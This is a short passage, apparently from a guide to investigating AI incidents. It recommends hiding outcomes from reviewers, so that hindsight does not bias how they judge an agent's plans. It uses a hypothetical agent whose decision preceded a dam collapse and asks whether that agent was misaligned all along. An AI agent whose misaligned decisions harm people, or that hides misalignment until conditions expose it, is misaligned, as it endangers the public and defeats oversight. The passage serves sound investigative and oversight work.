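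They can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome from whoever classifies the behaviour. For the dam, a reviewer could read 20 of the agent's plans from rainy evenings, each cut off at the moment of decision, without knowing which one preceded the collapse. If the reviewer finds the fatal plan no worse than the others, then either none of the plans was the result of misalignment, or the agent had been misaligned for months and earlier storms had been too weak to expose it. Investigators can use the reruns to tell which. An investigator who reads only the fatal plan might wrongly conclude that the agent changed that night and spend weeks looking for the cause.
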